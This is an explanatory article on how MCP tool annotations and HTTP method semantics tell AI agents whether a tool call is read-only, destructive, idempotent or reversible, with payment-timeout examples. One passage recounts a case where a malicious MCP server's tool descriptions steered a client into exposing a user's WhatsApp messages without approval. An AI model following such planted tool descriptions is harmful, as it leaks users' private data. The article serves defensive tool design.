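# How tool providers declare side effects, reversibility and idempotency to AI agents

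## Tools, side effects and interrupted work

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it work on a task over several steps, choosing each step in light of earlier results. The model produces only text, so to look up a balance, change a file or charge a credit card it needs a tool, which is an operation that the model can request by name, with arguments, and that outside software carries out. The tool's publisher provides a name, a description and a list of accepted arguments, and may also state how the operation behaves, for example that it changes nothing or that a caller can safely repeat it. An agent often has little other information about a tool's effects, because it cannot inspect the system that a call reaches. If a call returns no response, the agent may be unable to tell whether the call had any effect.

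### The path of a tool call

According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, a Claude model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The application around the model, known as the client, runs the operation or passes it on, then includes the output in its next message to the model. The model then requests another tool or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps and also leaves execution to the application. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, but the model still works from a returned result. It receives the tool's definition and any output that comes back, but doesn't see the code that runs.

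Anthropic says that in the vast majority of tool-use traffic, one developer writes both the client and the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol Anthropic introduced in November 2024, serves the other case, in which someone else publishes and runs the tool. By May 2026 it had become the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency.

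In *Tools*, a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, a client first requests a list of tools from a server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for its arguments, and optional annotations about its behaviour. Once the model selects a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the operation and returns a result with a flag marking success or error. If the operation changes something in another system, the server passes the request to that system. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) shows this arrangement in a diagram, with the server between the client and a remote resource. A request to charge a card may therefore cross two network links, and the reply has to cross both on its way back.

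Control over the call changes hands along this path. The model picks the tool and fills in the arguments. The client decides whether to send the call, how long to wait for an answer and what to report to the model. It can also ask a person to approve the call first. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design to the application. (The specification calls the application the "host" and the component inside it that talks to one server the "client". Here "client" covers both.) Whoever runs the server controls what it does with the call. The system that holds the account, order book or mailbox makes the actual change, applying its own rules about what it accepts.

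### Service owners and tool providers

The service owner is the party that runs the system whose state a tool changes, and the tool provider is the party that publishes the tool's definition. A payment company that offers its own MCP server is both. But anyone with access to the company's public interface can write a server that translates tool calls into requests to that interface. The model then reads a description of charging a card written by someone who does not run the payment system and knows it only through its documentation and responses.

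The NSA guide describes a case of this involving WhatsApp. A third party had published an MCP server that gave agents access to a user's chats. Researchers connected the same client to a second, malicious server, whose tool descriptions steered the client into exposing WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. WhatsApp's owner had written neither server's tool descriptions.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out that a team that builds an agent and its tools together can record the properties of every operation, but a client using a shared interface has only the information the interface provides. The interface also hides the steps behind a call. A caller books a flight in one step, but the company selling the ticket runs a workflow of many steps, and if that workflow stalls partway, the caller cannot confirm the outcome.

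### Side effects, partial states and unknown outcomes

A side effect is any change a call makes beyond returning an answer. Anthropic's examples are sending an email, writing a file and updating a record. A call that corrects an earlier one has side effects too. A refund, for example, moves money a second time and adds its own entry to the customer's statement. A side effect can also lead to others that no tool can reverse. In one case from Trofimov and Novikov, a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it, and the withdrawal does not undo the supplier's action.

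Most tasks need several tool calls, so work can stop in a partial state, with some side effects in place and others missing. This can happen even when every call works as promised. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with 1,500 euros for a trip that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed and together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller is left with a ticket for a cancelled trip.

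Communication failures add a harder problem, because the caller may not know which partial state it is in. Programmers faced this long before language models. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994) that software running across several machines needs different treatment from software on one, in part because some of it can fail while the rest keeps running.

Suppose a client sends a request to charge a card and gets no reply within thirty seconds. The request may have been lost on the way, in which case the card was not charged. The payment company may have charged the card, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the charge will go through a minute later. The client can't tell whether the customer has paid. Lecture slides from Princeton University on failed remote calls add a crashed server to these possibilities and note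 that all of them may look the same to the client.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) defines this idea formally. Let *s* and *s′* be two hidden outcomes, such as "never ran" and "ran, reply lost", and let *o* be what the caller receives, such as a timeout. The outcomes are observation-equivalent for *o* if P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*) and if every check of the service's records, until the effect becomes visible there, returns the same result in both. Under the first condition, the timeout gives the caller no evidence about which outcome occurred, because by Bayes' rule an observation that is equally probable under two hypotheses does not change their odds.

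The second condition concerns checking whether the request succeeded. A client that finds the charge it requested in a list of recent charges knows the request went through, but if the charge is missing, the request may have been lost or may still be in the queue. How much the client can learn also depends on the service. Li built a test environment of six simulated services, modelled on common commercial practice, in which the billing service lists a new charge at once, a search of sent mail lags by two minutes, and one social network offers no list of posts.

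The outcome is then unknown to the caller, whose call has returned no answer and may or may not have taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov stress that "unknown" describes only the caller's knowledge, since the charge itself either exists or does not. They also point out a difference from ordinary databases. When a database transaction spans several machines and one of them loses contact, the machines run a recovery procedure that eventually gives every participant the outcome. An independent company's tool runs no such procedure with the agent that calls it, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers some way to find out.

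The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can still leave a client unsure whether an action took place. Its *Cancellation* (2026) says that a client should set a time limit on every request and, when the limit passes, cancel the request and stop waiting. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or cannot stop. The client should ignore any response that arrives afterwards, even though that response could show whether the action took place. These rules cover only the link between client and server. If the server has already forwarded the request to a payment company, that company determines what happens to it.

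The protocol itself also does not link a second attempt to the first. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in announcing its 28 July 2026 revision that any copy of a server can now handle any request, because the protocol no longer keeps a session between calls. A repeated charge request may therefore reach a copy with no record of the original, unless the provider has arranged for one.

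A tool call that returns an error may still have had side effects. *Advanced error handling*, part of the payment company Stripe's developer documentation, advises developers to treat the result of a request as indeterminate when Stripe's servers return code 500, the general signal for an internal failure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification classifies failures of an outside interface as tool execution errors, which it describes as feedback that models can use to "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". If the provider of an MCP server for Stripe passes on a code 500 as a tool execution error without further comment, the model has a reason to try again when the customer may already have paid.

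### A charge, an order and an email

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to complete a sale. The agent must charge a customer $240, create a shipping order and send a confirmation email. A payment company owns the system that holds the charges, the shop runs its own order system, and a mail service sends the email. The agent calls the charging tool first, and the call times out.

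Each of the three steps has either taken effect or not, which makes 2³ = 8 combinations. One is the finished task, one is no change at all, and the other six are partial states. An agent that continues after the timeout without repeating the charge could end up in any of the eight.

| What the agent does after the timeout | What has reached the agent | State if the charge never ran | State if the charge went through |
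|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | A timeout | Nothing has changed | Customer has paid; no order, no email |
| Creates the order, then stops | A timeout, an order confirmation | Goods will ship unpaid; no email | Paid and ordered; customer has no confirmation |
| Creates the order and sends the email | A timeout, two confirmations | Goods will ship unpaid; customer believes the sale is complete | Task complete |
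| Finds that the order system refuses the order, sends the email anyway | A timeout, a refusal, an email confirmation | Customer has a confirmation for a sale that does not exist | Customer has paid and has a confirmation; nothing will ship |

In every row, the agent's messages are consistent with two states of the world. After all three steps, the agent's record is the same whether or not the shop received its money. If the charge was slow, the state can move from the third column to the fourth after the agent has checked, found no charge and reported that the customer owes nothing. In one of the faults that Li simulates, a request takes effect between 40 seconds and two hours after the agent sends it.

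Trofimov and Novikov identify three risky responses to a charge that times out. The agent can carry on as though the charge had succeeded. It can repeat the charge, and if the second attempt succeeds, the customer has paid either 240 dollars or 480, depending on whether the first attempt also went through. It can also refund the unconfirmed charge, but if no payment took place and the payment system doesn't check for a matching one, the shop gives away 240 dollars. Waiting avoids these errors but leaves the sale unfinished, perhaps with the customer's money already taken. Even a success message doesn't quite prove that the customer was charged only once. Li includes a fault in which the network delivers one request twice, the service executes both copies, and the agent receives an ordinary confirmation.

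When it is unclear whether an operation went through, Stripe recommends that a business's engineers look up the affected object, inspect the request in Stripe's online dashboard and check the notices Stripe sends to the business's systems when something changes. If that fails, Stripe advises them to contact support before repeating the operation. An agent can do these things only if somebody has given it tools for them.

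The provider of the charging tool could have declared beforehand that the tool moves money, that a refund can offset a charge, or that the service will carry out a request at most once if the caller labels every attempt with the same identifier, called an idempotency key. Such a declaration can be a hint, which informs a decision and may be wrong, or a contract, which is a promise that something enforces. The provider may be the payment company or an unrelated third party that has wrapped its interface. The declaration helps only if it is true and the client or the model acts on it.

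The other question is who should say which of the six partial states are acceptable, and for how long. A customer who has paid but has no order may be a minor problem after ten minutes and a serious one after a week. The agent and its client know that an order and an email were supposed to follow the charge, but they don't know how the payment company treats a charge with no follow-up. The payment company knows how it treats such a charge, but not what was supposed to follow it. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the server that handles the charge cannot see the order or the email.

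## Read-only and destructive labels in HTTP and the Model Context Protocol

The simplest thing a provider can declare about an operation is whether it changes anything. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use to exchange requests, has included such a declaration for decades. Each HTTP request begins with a word called the method. GET asks for a copy of something, PUT replaces it, DELETE removes it, and POST gives the server data to process by its own rules. The HTTP standard classifies these methods as safe or unsafe, and it defines the distinction more carefully than MCP later did for tools.

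### Safe methods in HTTP

An HTTP method is safe if a client using it does not request or expect any change of state on the server. Reasonable use should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe, while PUT, DELETE and POST are unsafe. HEAD retrieves the details of a page without the page itself, OPTIONS returns what the server permits, and TRACE tests the route to the server.

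A safe request can still have side effects. Most servers log every request, and enough requests could fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking on an advertisement may send a GET request for which the advertising company bills the advertiser. Both requests are safe under HTTP because the client did not ask for the log entry or the bill and cannot be held accountable for them. "Read-only" has the same sense here, so a caller may treat a read-only call as changing nothing for which the caller would be accountable.

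The distinction between safe and unsafe methods exists for software that acts without a person watching. A search engine's crawler follows every link it finds, and a browser may fetch a page before the user clicks on it. Both can do this without risking damage as long as they use only safe methods. Browsers should also make the difference visible, so that users know an action is unsafe before they request it.

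Whoever runs the server is responsible for keeping safe methods, such as GET, read-only. Some web-based editing software puts the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete", and a crawler that followed such links with GET would delete pages. Under the standard, the owner must disable the deletion when a request for that address uses a safe method.

An HTTP client chooses a method for each request, so one address can serve reads through GET and deletions through DELETE. An MCP tool call has no equivalent of the method. Tool calls sent over HTTP use POST, whether the tool looks up the weather or charges a card. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision of 28 July 2026 also requires these requests to carry headers for the protocol operation and the tool's name. Machines that relay a request can then see which tool it concerns, but a name is poor evidence of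 what the tool changes. MCP therefore needs its own labels, which it attaches to the tool's definition instead of to the request.

### The four hints in MCP

The Model Context Protocol project added tool annotations in its revision of 26 March 2025 to let providers describe, for example, whether a tool is read-only or destructive. One of these optional fields, the title, is a display name. The other four are each true or false, and the protocol's schema defines them as follows.

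| Hint | If true | If false | Default | When it has meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify its environment | false | Always |
| destructiveHint | The tool may perform destructive updates | It performs only additive updates | true | Only if readOnlyHint is false |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | A repeated call may have a further effect | false | Only if readOnlyHint is false |
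| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | Its domain of interaction is closed | true | Always |

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification lists no changes to the four annotations. Its page on tools still requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A later section covers whether providers label their tools truthfully.

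The schema illustrates openWorldHint with a web search tool, whose world is open, and a memory tool, whose world is closed. In a March 2026 blog post on the annotations, the Model Context Protocol project explained that the other three hints mostly help a client decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call, while openWorldHint also matters afterwards, because a tool that reaches outside may bring back text written by a stranger. The project acknowledged that "external" has no fixed meaning. Depending on where the server runs, it might cover anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine.

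The destructiveHint and idempotentHint fields have meaning only when a tool is not read-only, since a tool that modifies nothing can neither destroy anything nor add to its effect on a second call. A client should therefore check readOnlyHint first. If it is true, the client can ignore those two hints, which leaves two kinds of read-only tool, open-world and closed. If it is false or missing, all three other hints count, and they combine in eight ways. In total, ten of the sixteen possible settings are meaningful.

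In the Model Context Protocol schema, destructiveHint is meaningful only when readOnlyHint is false, which matters when a provider makes a mistake. Suppose a tool that deletes files correctly has destructiveHint set to true, but also has readOnlyHint set to true because someone carelessly copied it from another tool. A client that applies the rule literally ignores the warning and treats the deletion as a read. A more cautious client would take the contradiction as a sign that the definition is wrong. The schema contains no instruction for this case.

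### An unlabelled tool

Each annotation defaults to the more cautious of its two values, so a tool without annotations counts as not read-only, potentially destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. If the client applies these defaults correctly, leaving out a label never makes a tool look safer than it is.

In *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's C# library, destructiveHint can be true, false or empty. Many programmers habitually treat an empty value as false. That is correct for readOnlyHint and idempotentHint, but an empty destructiveHint or openWorldHint should be read as true. Code that reads them as false would treat an unlabelled tool that deletes a database as making only additive changes.

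Because the defaults are pessimistic, a client that honours them will ask for approval before a harmless lookup if the tool has no annotations. The provider can prevent these requests by adding one line to the definition, but this incentive has worked only in part. Many servers ship without annotations, according to the March 2026 post, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The project's own example server, Everything, had annotations on only one tool until olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, extended them to all 18, with every hint given explicitly. The maintainers merged the change on 17 May 2026, almost fourteen months after the hints entered the protocol.

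Writing out every hint is useful even where it repeats a default, because an explicit value shows that somebody considered the question. If a hint is missing, the provider may agree with the default or may not have thought about it.

### Labels for the charge, the order and the email

The online shop's agent has three tools, one for each step of the sale. A fourth tool, to look up a charge, would help it after a timeout. A provider who applied the definitions literally and from the shop's point of view would label the tools as follows.

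| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the card | false | false | false | true |
| Create the order | false | false | false | false |
| Send the email | false | false | false | true |
| Look up a charge | true | no meaning | no meaning | true |

The readOnlyHint values are straightforward because the first three tools change something at the shop's request and the lookup doesn't. The destructiveHint values are more surprising. The schema explains "destructive" only by contrast with "additive", and a charge is additive in the bookkeeping sense because it adds an entry to the payment company's records and overwrites nothing. The March 2026 post recommends false for additive operations, so the provider has good grounds for that value. A customer who has just lost $240 might still consider the charge destructive, and another careful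 provider might set the hint to true so that clients show a warning. Both readings fit the schema, which doesn't address the effect on the customer's money.

Setting idempotentHint to true means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. A second charge takes another $240, a second order may send another parcel, and a second email gives the customer another message. The provider could set the hint to true for the charging tool if the tool required an idempotency key as an argument and the payment company honoured it, because an identical call would carry the same key.

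The last column depends on who labels the tool. The payment company is an outside party to the shop, but if it publishes the charging tool itself, it could reasonably treat its own system as a closed domain and set openWorldHint to false. The order system belongs to the shop, so a closed label fits, even though the system triggers a delivery outside the shop.

The charge and the email get identical labels, even though the shop can refund a charge but cannot recall an email. None of the four hints indicates whether an effect can be undone. A client has to get that information from the tool's description or elsewhere to decide which call needs more caution.

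When the charge times out, the client can tell from the labels that it shouldn't repeat the call blindly, but not whether the charge went through. The charging tool has no field for naming the lookup that would show this, because hints on one tool can't refer to another. The provider can mention the lookup in the description and rely on the model to read it. Without any labels, a client that followed the defaults would treat the lookup as just as dangerous as the charge, and might interrupt the user to ask permission to check whether the customer has paid.

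### A read that costs money

Some read-only calls cost money. Suppose the shop subscribes to a service that sells credit reports for $2 each and gives its agent a tool to fetch one. The tool returns information without changing the report, so a provider might well set readOnlyHint to true.

Under HTTP's definition, the answer is less obvious than with the advertisement, where a third party paid and the person who clicked had no part in the arrangement. Here the shop itself pays and knows the price. Because it expects the fee and would be answerable for the bill, a material charge to the caller seems to make the call more than a read on the accountability test. One can still argue that the request is for a report and that the fee follows from a contract the shop signed earlier.

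MCP's definition of a read-only tool gives providers less guidance than HTTP's definition of a safe method. A read-only tool "does not modify its environment", but the schema does not define the environment. A strict reading would exclude every tool whose server keeps a log, while a loose reading would admit a tool that empties a prepaid balance. HTTP avoids both problems because its definition depends on what the client requested and can be held accountable for. MCP has no such clause.

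If a provider sets readOnlyHint to true for a lookup that charges $2 per report, idempotentHint has no meaning, so the provider can't use it to show that a second call costs another $2. A client that runs read-only tools without asking could then let an agent stuck in a loop fetch the same report fifty times, for $100. If the provider instead sets readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and idempotentHint all to false, the labels correctly convey that each call adds something, but true-or-false labels can't state the amount, and the client treats a lookup like a purchase. That seems the better error for a fee of a few dollars, but hardly anyone would accept the approval requests for a search that costs a hundredth of a cent.

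### Overwriting a file

A tool that overwrites a named file with new text is destructive because the old contents are lost. It is also idempotent, because writing the same text again leaves the file unchanged. If the tool only writes to a private folder, its domain is closed. Its Model Context Protocol annotations are `readOnlyHint` false, `destructiveHint` true, `idempotentHint` true and `openWorldHint` false.

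An idempotent tool can still be destructive. HTTP's PUT method, for example, replaces what is at an address, and the standard lists it as unsafe and idempotent. A client should be careful about making such a call at all, but if it has made the call and received no answer, it can send the same call again. A tool that adds a line to the end of a file destroys nothing, but it is not idempotent, because repeating the call adds the line a second time.

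A write destroys nothing if the file does not yet exist. The schema allows for this because destructiveHint means that the tool "may" perform destructive updates, so the label fits a tool that destroys data only on some calls. The right value is less clear for a folder that keeps every earlier version. An overwrite there adds a version and the user can get the old text back, so a provider could defend either value.

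### A tool that runs any database query

SQL is the language programs use to send queries and commands to a database. A tool that accepts any SQL query can do nearly anything to the data, so whether a call counts as read-only or destructive depends on the query.

| Query | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint |
|---|---|---|---|
| List today's orders | true | no meaning | no meaning |
| Add a line to the sales record | false | false | false |
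| Set the price of an item to $10 | false | true | true |
| Raise the price of an item by $1 | false | true | false |
| Delete all orders from 2019 | false | true | true |

A general tool's definition carries one label for all the operations it can perform, so the provider has to choose the most cautious value for each hint, which is false for read-only, true for destructive and false for idempotent. These are also the defaults, so labeling such a tool accurately adds nothing for these three hints. The specification's page on tools illustrates another feature with such a tool, which runs SQL on a Google database and has no annotations.

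A read-only label on a tool is true only if no call with permitted arguments can change anything, whatever state the service is in. One call that makes a change is enough to falsify the label, even if thousands of others make none.

A provider can avoid much of this by splitting the tool into one that accepts only read queries, with the database set to reject anything else, and another that makes changes. The first can then be accurately labeled read-only. HTTP similarly has a separate method for each broad kind of effect. Splitting a tool requires no change to the protocol and suits cases where the line between reading and writing is known in advance. However, it gives the model more tools to choose from, and some providers prefer a few versatile tools to many narrow ones.

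### Asking for labels for a particular call

Sam Morrow of GitHub proposed another remedy, called Tool Resolution, in *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025). (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the formal route for changing MCP.) His example is a tool called manage_files, which reads or deletes files depending on an argument named "action". Because its provider must label the whole tool destructive, users face confirmation dialogs even for harmless reads. Morrow adds that versatile tools become unpleasant to use and that models may avoid tools labeled destructive, though he gives no measurements for the claim about models.

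The proposal adds one exchange before the call:

1. The server announces that it supports resolution, and the provider marks the tools to which this applies.
2. The model picks manage_files with the action "read". Before sending the call, the client sends the server a request named tools/resolve, with the same tool name and the same arguments.
3. The server returns the complete tool definition again, with labels for this particular use. Here readOnlyHint is true and destructiveHint is false.
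4. The client decides, on the basis of these labels, whether to ask the user, and then sends the ordinary call.

The labels in the original list remain as the worst case. A client that doesn't support or use resolution relies on those labels, so it may be more cautious than necessary. Existing servers and clients would continue to work unchanged. In the notation above, the server would only need to give a label that holds for the *a* it receives, rather than for every *a*.

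In Morrow's first draft, the server returned only a tool's annotations. A reviewer, findleyr, warned that MCP might accumulate a separate preliminary request for each kind of information, and pointed to the Language Server Protocol, which connects code editors with programming tools and lets a client ask a server to complete a half-filled entry. Morrow therefore changed the design so that the server returns the whole tool definition. The definition could later include the price of a call or the permissions it needs, though he left both out of the proposal. Permissions are already a problem for him because each tool on GitHub's server has one fixed requirement. The server has to ask for every permission at the outset, when ideally it would let an agent read public code without special rights and ask for more only when the agent wants private code.

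Connor Peet of Microsoft supported the idea but found gaps in it. The second definition also lists the accepted arguments, and Peet asked what a client should do if the two lists differ, since that could invalidate the arguments the client had just sent. He also questioned a clause that lets clients skip resolution when the original labels are "acceptable". Morrow replied that he had in mind a client that would not consult the user anyway, so the answer would make no difference.

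With resolution, the correct label would still depend on the service's state. A server could check that a file does not exist and report that the write would only add data, but someone else could create the file before the write arrives. This becomes more likely the longer a user takes to approve the call. The server could instead answer from the arguments alone and assume the worst about everything else, but it would then give some unnecessary warnings. Resolution also requires the server to work out the effect of each call before performing it, which is trivial for an argument with the value "read" but much harder for a long SQL query. The answer is still a hint from the same provider as the original label.

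Clients cannot yet send a tools/resolve request, because the July 2026 revision does not include one. On 21 November 2025, Morrow opened the proposal to add it. The proposal moved to draft status on 4 February 2026, when it gained a sponsor. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, still lists it as a draft.

### Other proposed labels

The charter belongs to the Tool Annotations Interest Group, which formed to look at the competing proposals together. Morrow leads it with Robert Reichel of OpenAI, and its initial members also include people from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The group can recommend changes to the specification but not approve them, because they still go through the SEP process. Its open questions include whether labels should be able to change between calls, whether results should carry labels too, and whether MCP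 should have a few well-defined hints or a larger, extensible vocabulary.

Judging by its title, SEP-1984 (Comprehensive Tool Annotations) is the broadest of the proposals. It is aimed at governance and user experience. The charter lists it as a draft, and the July revision does not include it. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer of the protocol, wrote of an early version that he could not see how its annotations would change a client's behavior. The March 2026 post turned his objection into the first question for any new label, which is whether a client would act differently because of it. Each existing hint passes this test, since a client can skip a confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before a destructive one, retry an idempotent one, and check the output of an open-world one for planted instructions. A price label would pass too, since a client could compare the price with a budget.

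SEP-1913, also a draft, by Morrow and Reichel, concerns the data in a call more than its effects. It would let clients and servers mark requests and results as sensitive or private and keep those marks attached as the data moves between tools. Three narrower ideas, for labels on unsafe output, secrets and trusted tools, had no sponsor in March 2026 and are not on the group's agenda.

The post also asks whether a proposed label is a hint or a contract, and whether it remains useful when some servers get it wrong. If a server wrongly sets the existing `idempotentHint` to true on a charging tool, a client that relies on it to retry after a timeout can charge the customer twice. The hint is therefore of little use for payments unless a stronger guarantee backs it.

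A provider who needs another label can put it in `_meta`, a general-purpose field of the tool definition, under a key that includes the provider's domain name. The project recommends this as a way to test an idea before writing a proposal. It works well when the same organisation runs the server and the client. Other organisations' clients will not recognise the key, so if a shop labelled its email tool "cannot be undone" this way, only clients it had written or adapted could use the label.

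## Reversible, destructive and compensable actions

The shop's charge and its confirmation email carry the same MCP labels, so a client can treat them differently based on whether they can be undone only if it gets that information from another source. "Undone" can also mean several things. Restoring a document from the trash returns the same document, whereas a refund leaves the original payment in the records.

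### Four ways to undo an action

*Restoration* brings back the earlier state, so that every later request to the service gets the answer it would have got if the action had never happened. For example, if a calendar tool called update_event moves a meeting from two o'clock to three, a second call with the old time restores the calendar. The tool's reply may not include the old time, so an agent that wants to be able to undo the change has to read the event first. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) gives similar examples, such as creating a draft document and then deleting it, and warns that these cases are rarer than a list of tools suggests.

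With *soft deletion*, the service marks an item as deleted and hides it from ordinary requests, but keeps the data for a retention period before erasing it. A hypothetical file service with a 30-day period might offer the tools trash_file, restore_file and purge_file. If an agent trashes a file on 1 March, restore_file can recover it until 31 March, unless somebody calls purge_file first. The service owner sets the period, and a third party that publishes the tools can only copy it from the owner's documentation. That copy goes out of date if the owner changes the period. A long period is a drawback when a user asks an agent to erase something sensitive, such as a medical record, because a soft-deleted record stays recoverable until the period ends.

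*Compensation* offsets an action without erasing it. For example, a program refunds a Stripe payment by sending a request with the payment's identifier to the refunds endpoint. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the request can include an amount in cents for a partial refund. A business can refund a charge several times, as long as the total doesn't exceed the original amount. Each refund is a new object with its own status, and the original charge stays on record.

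A *corrected version* leaves the faulty item where it is and adds a later one to replace it. For example, an agent that has emailed the wrong delivery date can send another email with the right date. Similarly, `git revert`, a command in the version-control program Git, records a new change that cancels an earlier one. The current files then match the old ones, but the history still contains the mistake, and anyone who downloaded the faulty version still has it. Whether this counts as restoring the earlier state therefore depends on whether one compares only the current files or also the history and other people's copies.

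Writers on agents don't use these words consistently. In the tianpan.co post above, a refund is a compensation that leaves a residue. *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), published on the same site less than three months later, classes a refundable charge as "reversible but costly" and reserves "compensation" for cases such as a corrective email. A client that receives only the label "reversible" can't tell which meaning the provider intended.

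### Destructive and irreversible

MCP distinguishes destructive from additive updates by what a call does to existing data, whereas reversibility depends on whether someone can undo the call's effects afterwards. A provider would normally call a tool that moves a file to the trash destructive, because it removes the file from its folder, yet the user can get the file back. Sending an email is additive, since it puts one message in the sender's records and another in the recipient's inbox, but the sender can delete only their own copy.

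An action can also be both destructive and irreversible, like purging a file, or neither, like saving a draft. But a client that warns the user only when destructiveHint is true will interrupt them before a harmless cleanup of old files. It will also allow an email to a thousand customers to go out without a warning if the provider followed the schema literally and labelled the email tool additive.

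If a cautious provider sets destructiveHint to true on the email tool anyway, the client cannot distinguish a sent message that nobody can recall from a deleted file that the user could restore in a few seconds. If users see the same warning for both, they may learn to click through it.

### Time, caller and audience

Whether an action is reversible can change over time. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tests tool-using models in a simulated online shop where a customer can cancel an order until it ships. In these tests, the right outcome of an attempt to cancel a shipped order is that nothing irreversible happens. Items in the trash can be restored until a fixed date, while the time left to cancel an order depends on how quickly the warehouse ships it.

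Reversibility also depends on who asks. Stripe allows a business to cancel some card refunds "for a short period of time", but only through its online dashboard. An employee who logs in can therefore stop a mistaken refund that an agent, working through Stripe's programming interface, cannot. On a shared drive the owner of a folder might be able to restore a file that the agent's account can delete but not bring back. (Permission to delete doesn't imply permission to restore.)

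Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who has seen its effects. Deleting a draft that no one has opened removes every trace that matters, but once a colleague has read it, deletion doesn't remove what the colleague knows. Cancelling a meeting raises the same problem if the calendar notifies guests, because every guest receives a second notice. The consequences are more serious when someone has already acted on what they saw, as Trofimov and Novikov's supplier had done with the withdrawn offer. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only remedy is to control who can see an effect before it is final.

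Two 2026 posts on tianpan.co disagree about whether reversibility is a property of the tool or of the system it acts on. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists*, from May, places it in the system, so even a more capable model cannot know whether an action is reversible without being told. This view is closer to the truth, because a deleted row is recoverable in a database with soft deletion and lost in one without it. A July post instead treats reversibility as a static property of each tool, which a developer should classify before the agent runs. That advice is still practical, but the developer can settle only a rule in advance, such as "restorable for 30 days by the owner". A label on the tool cannot show whether a particular file is still within its 30 days when the agent acts.

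### The charge, from authorisation to refund

A card payment has two stages. At authorisation, the customer's bank approves the $240 and sets it aside. At capture, the shop collects it. A shop can run both at once or capture later. Until capture, the authorisation is a hold, a provisional effect covered in a later section. The payment's stage determines which operation undoes it and what that operation leaves behind.

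| State of the payment | Operation that undoes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, not captured | Cancel the payment | A cancelled payment object, which can take no further charges; no cost |
| Captured a short time ago | Refund, which may go through as a reversal | The charge drops off the customer's statement, with no separate credit; Stripe withholds no fee |
| Captured earlier | Refund | A charge and a credit; Stripe keeps its original processing fee; possibly an email to the customer |

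An agent has to know which row applies, because it should cancel an uncaptured payment but refund one that has succeeded. Both refund rows use the same request, and the shop learns only afterwards, from the refund's record, whether the customer will see a reversal or a credit. Stripe describes the window for reversals only as "shortly after" the charge, so an agent can't plan around it.

If the processing fee on the sale was $7, an ordinary refund returns $240 to the customer and the shop loses the $7. Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments* attributes much of the cost of a payment to banks and card networks, which also set rules about fees on refunded payments. Stripe keeps currency conversion fees too. Some businesses pay another fee to issue the refund, depending on their price plan and the payment method.

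The refund itself can also be delayed or fail. The customer typically sees the credit five to ten business days later. If the shop's available Stripe balance is too low, a card refund stays pending until the balance recovers, while refunds for other payment methods fail. A refund can also fail after Stripe has sent it if the customer's bank account is closed. The money may then take up to 30 days to return to the shop, which must find another way to pay the customer. For some methods, including certain bank transfers, Stripe first emails the customer to ask for bank details, and the refund fails if the customer doesn't answer in time.

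A customer who sees an unexpected $240 charge may also complain to the bank before the refund appears. Stripe warns that with bank debits, a refund and a bank dispute can overlap and credit the customer twice for one payment. The compensating refund would then leave the shop $240 short.

The difference between cancelling and refunding is useful after the timeout in the running example. Trofimov and Novikov accept a refund tool that checks for the original charge first, because the tool then determines whether the charge exists and the agent doesn't have to guess. Stripe's interface provides part of this protection by requiring a refund to refer to an existing payment and not exceed it, so the shop can't refund money it never took.

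If the agent had obtained the payment's identifier before the charge timed out, it could also try to cancel the payment. If Stripe accepts, the customer will not be charged, and any delayed attempt to use that payment will fail with an error. If Stripe refuses, the agent must read the payment's status, because the payment may have succeeded or may still be in progress. If it succeeded, the customer was charged, and the agent can consider a refund or continue with the order. Cancelling gives up the sale, so an agent that only needs to know what happened should look the payment up instead.

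### Why one scale is not enough

Trofimov and Novikov describe operations along five dimensions: idempotence, invertibility, determinism, commutativity, and the timing and control of when an effect reaches the outside world. They reject a single ranking from fully reversible to irreversible, with more caution required for less reversible actions. An operation *f* on a state *x* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). Two operations *f* and *g* commute if *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), so their order makes no difference.

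Adding 1 to a counter is not idempotent, but two additions commute. Deleting a file is idempotent, but it doesn't commute with writing to the same file, because the file remains only if the write comes last. The deletion is easier to handle after a lost reply, since the agent can repeat it, but the addition is easier when two agents work at once. A single ranking of the two operations would therefore mislead a client about one of these problems.

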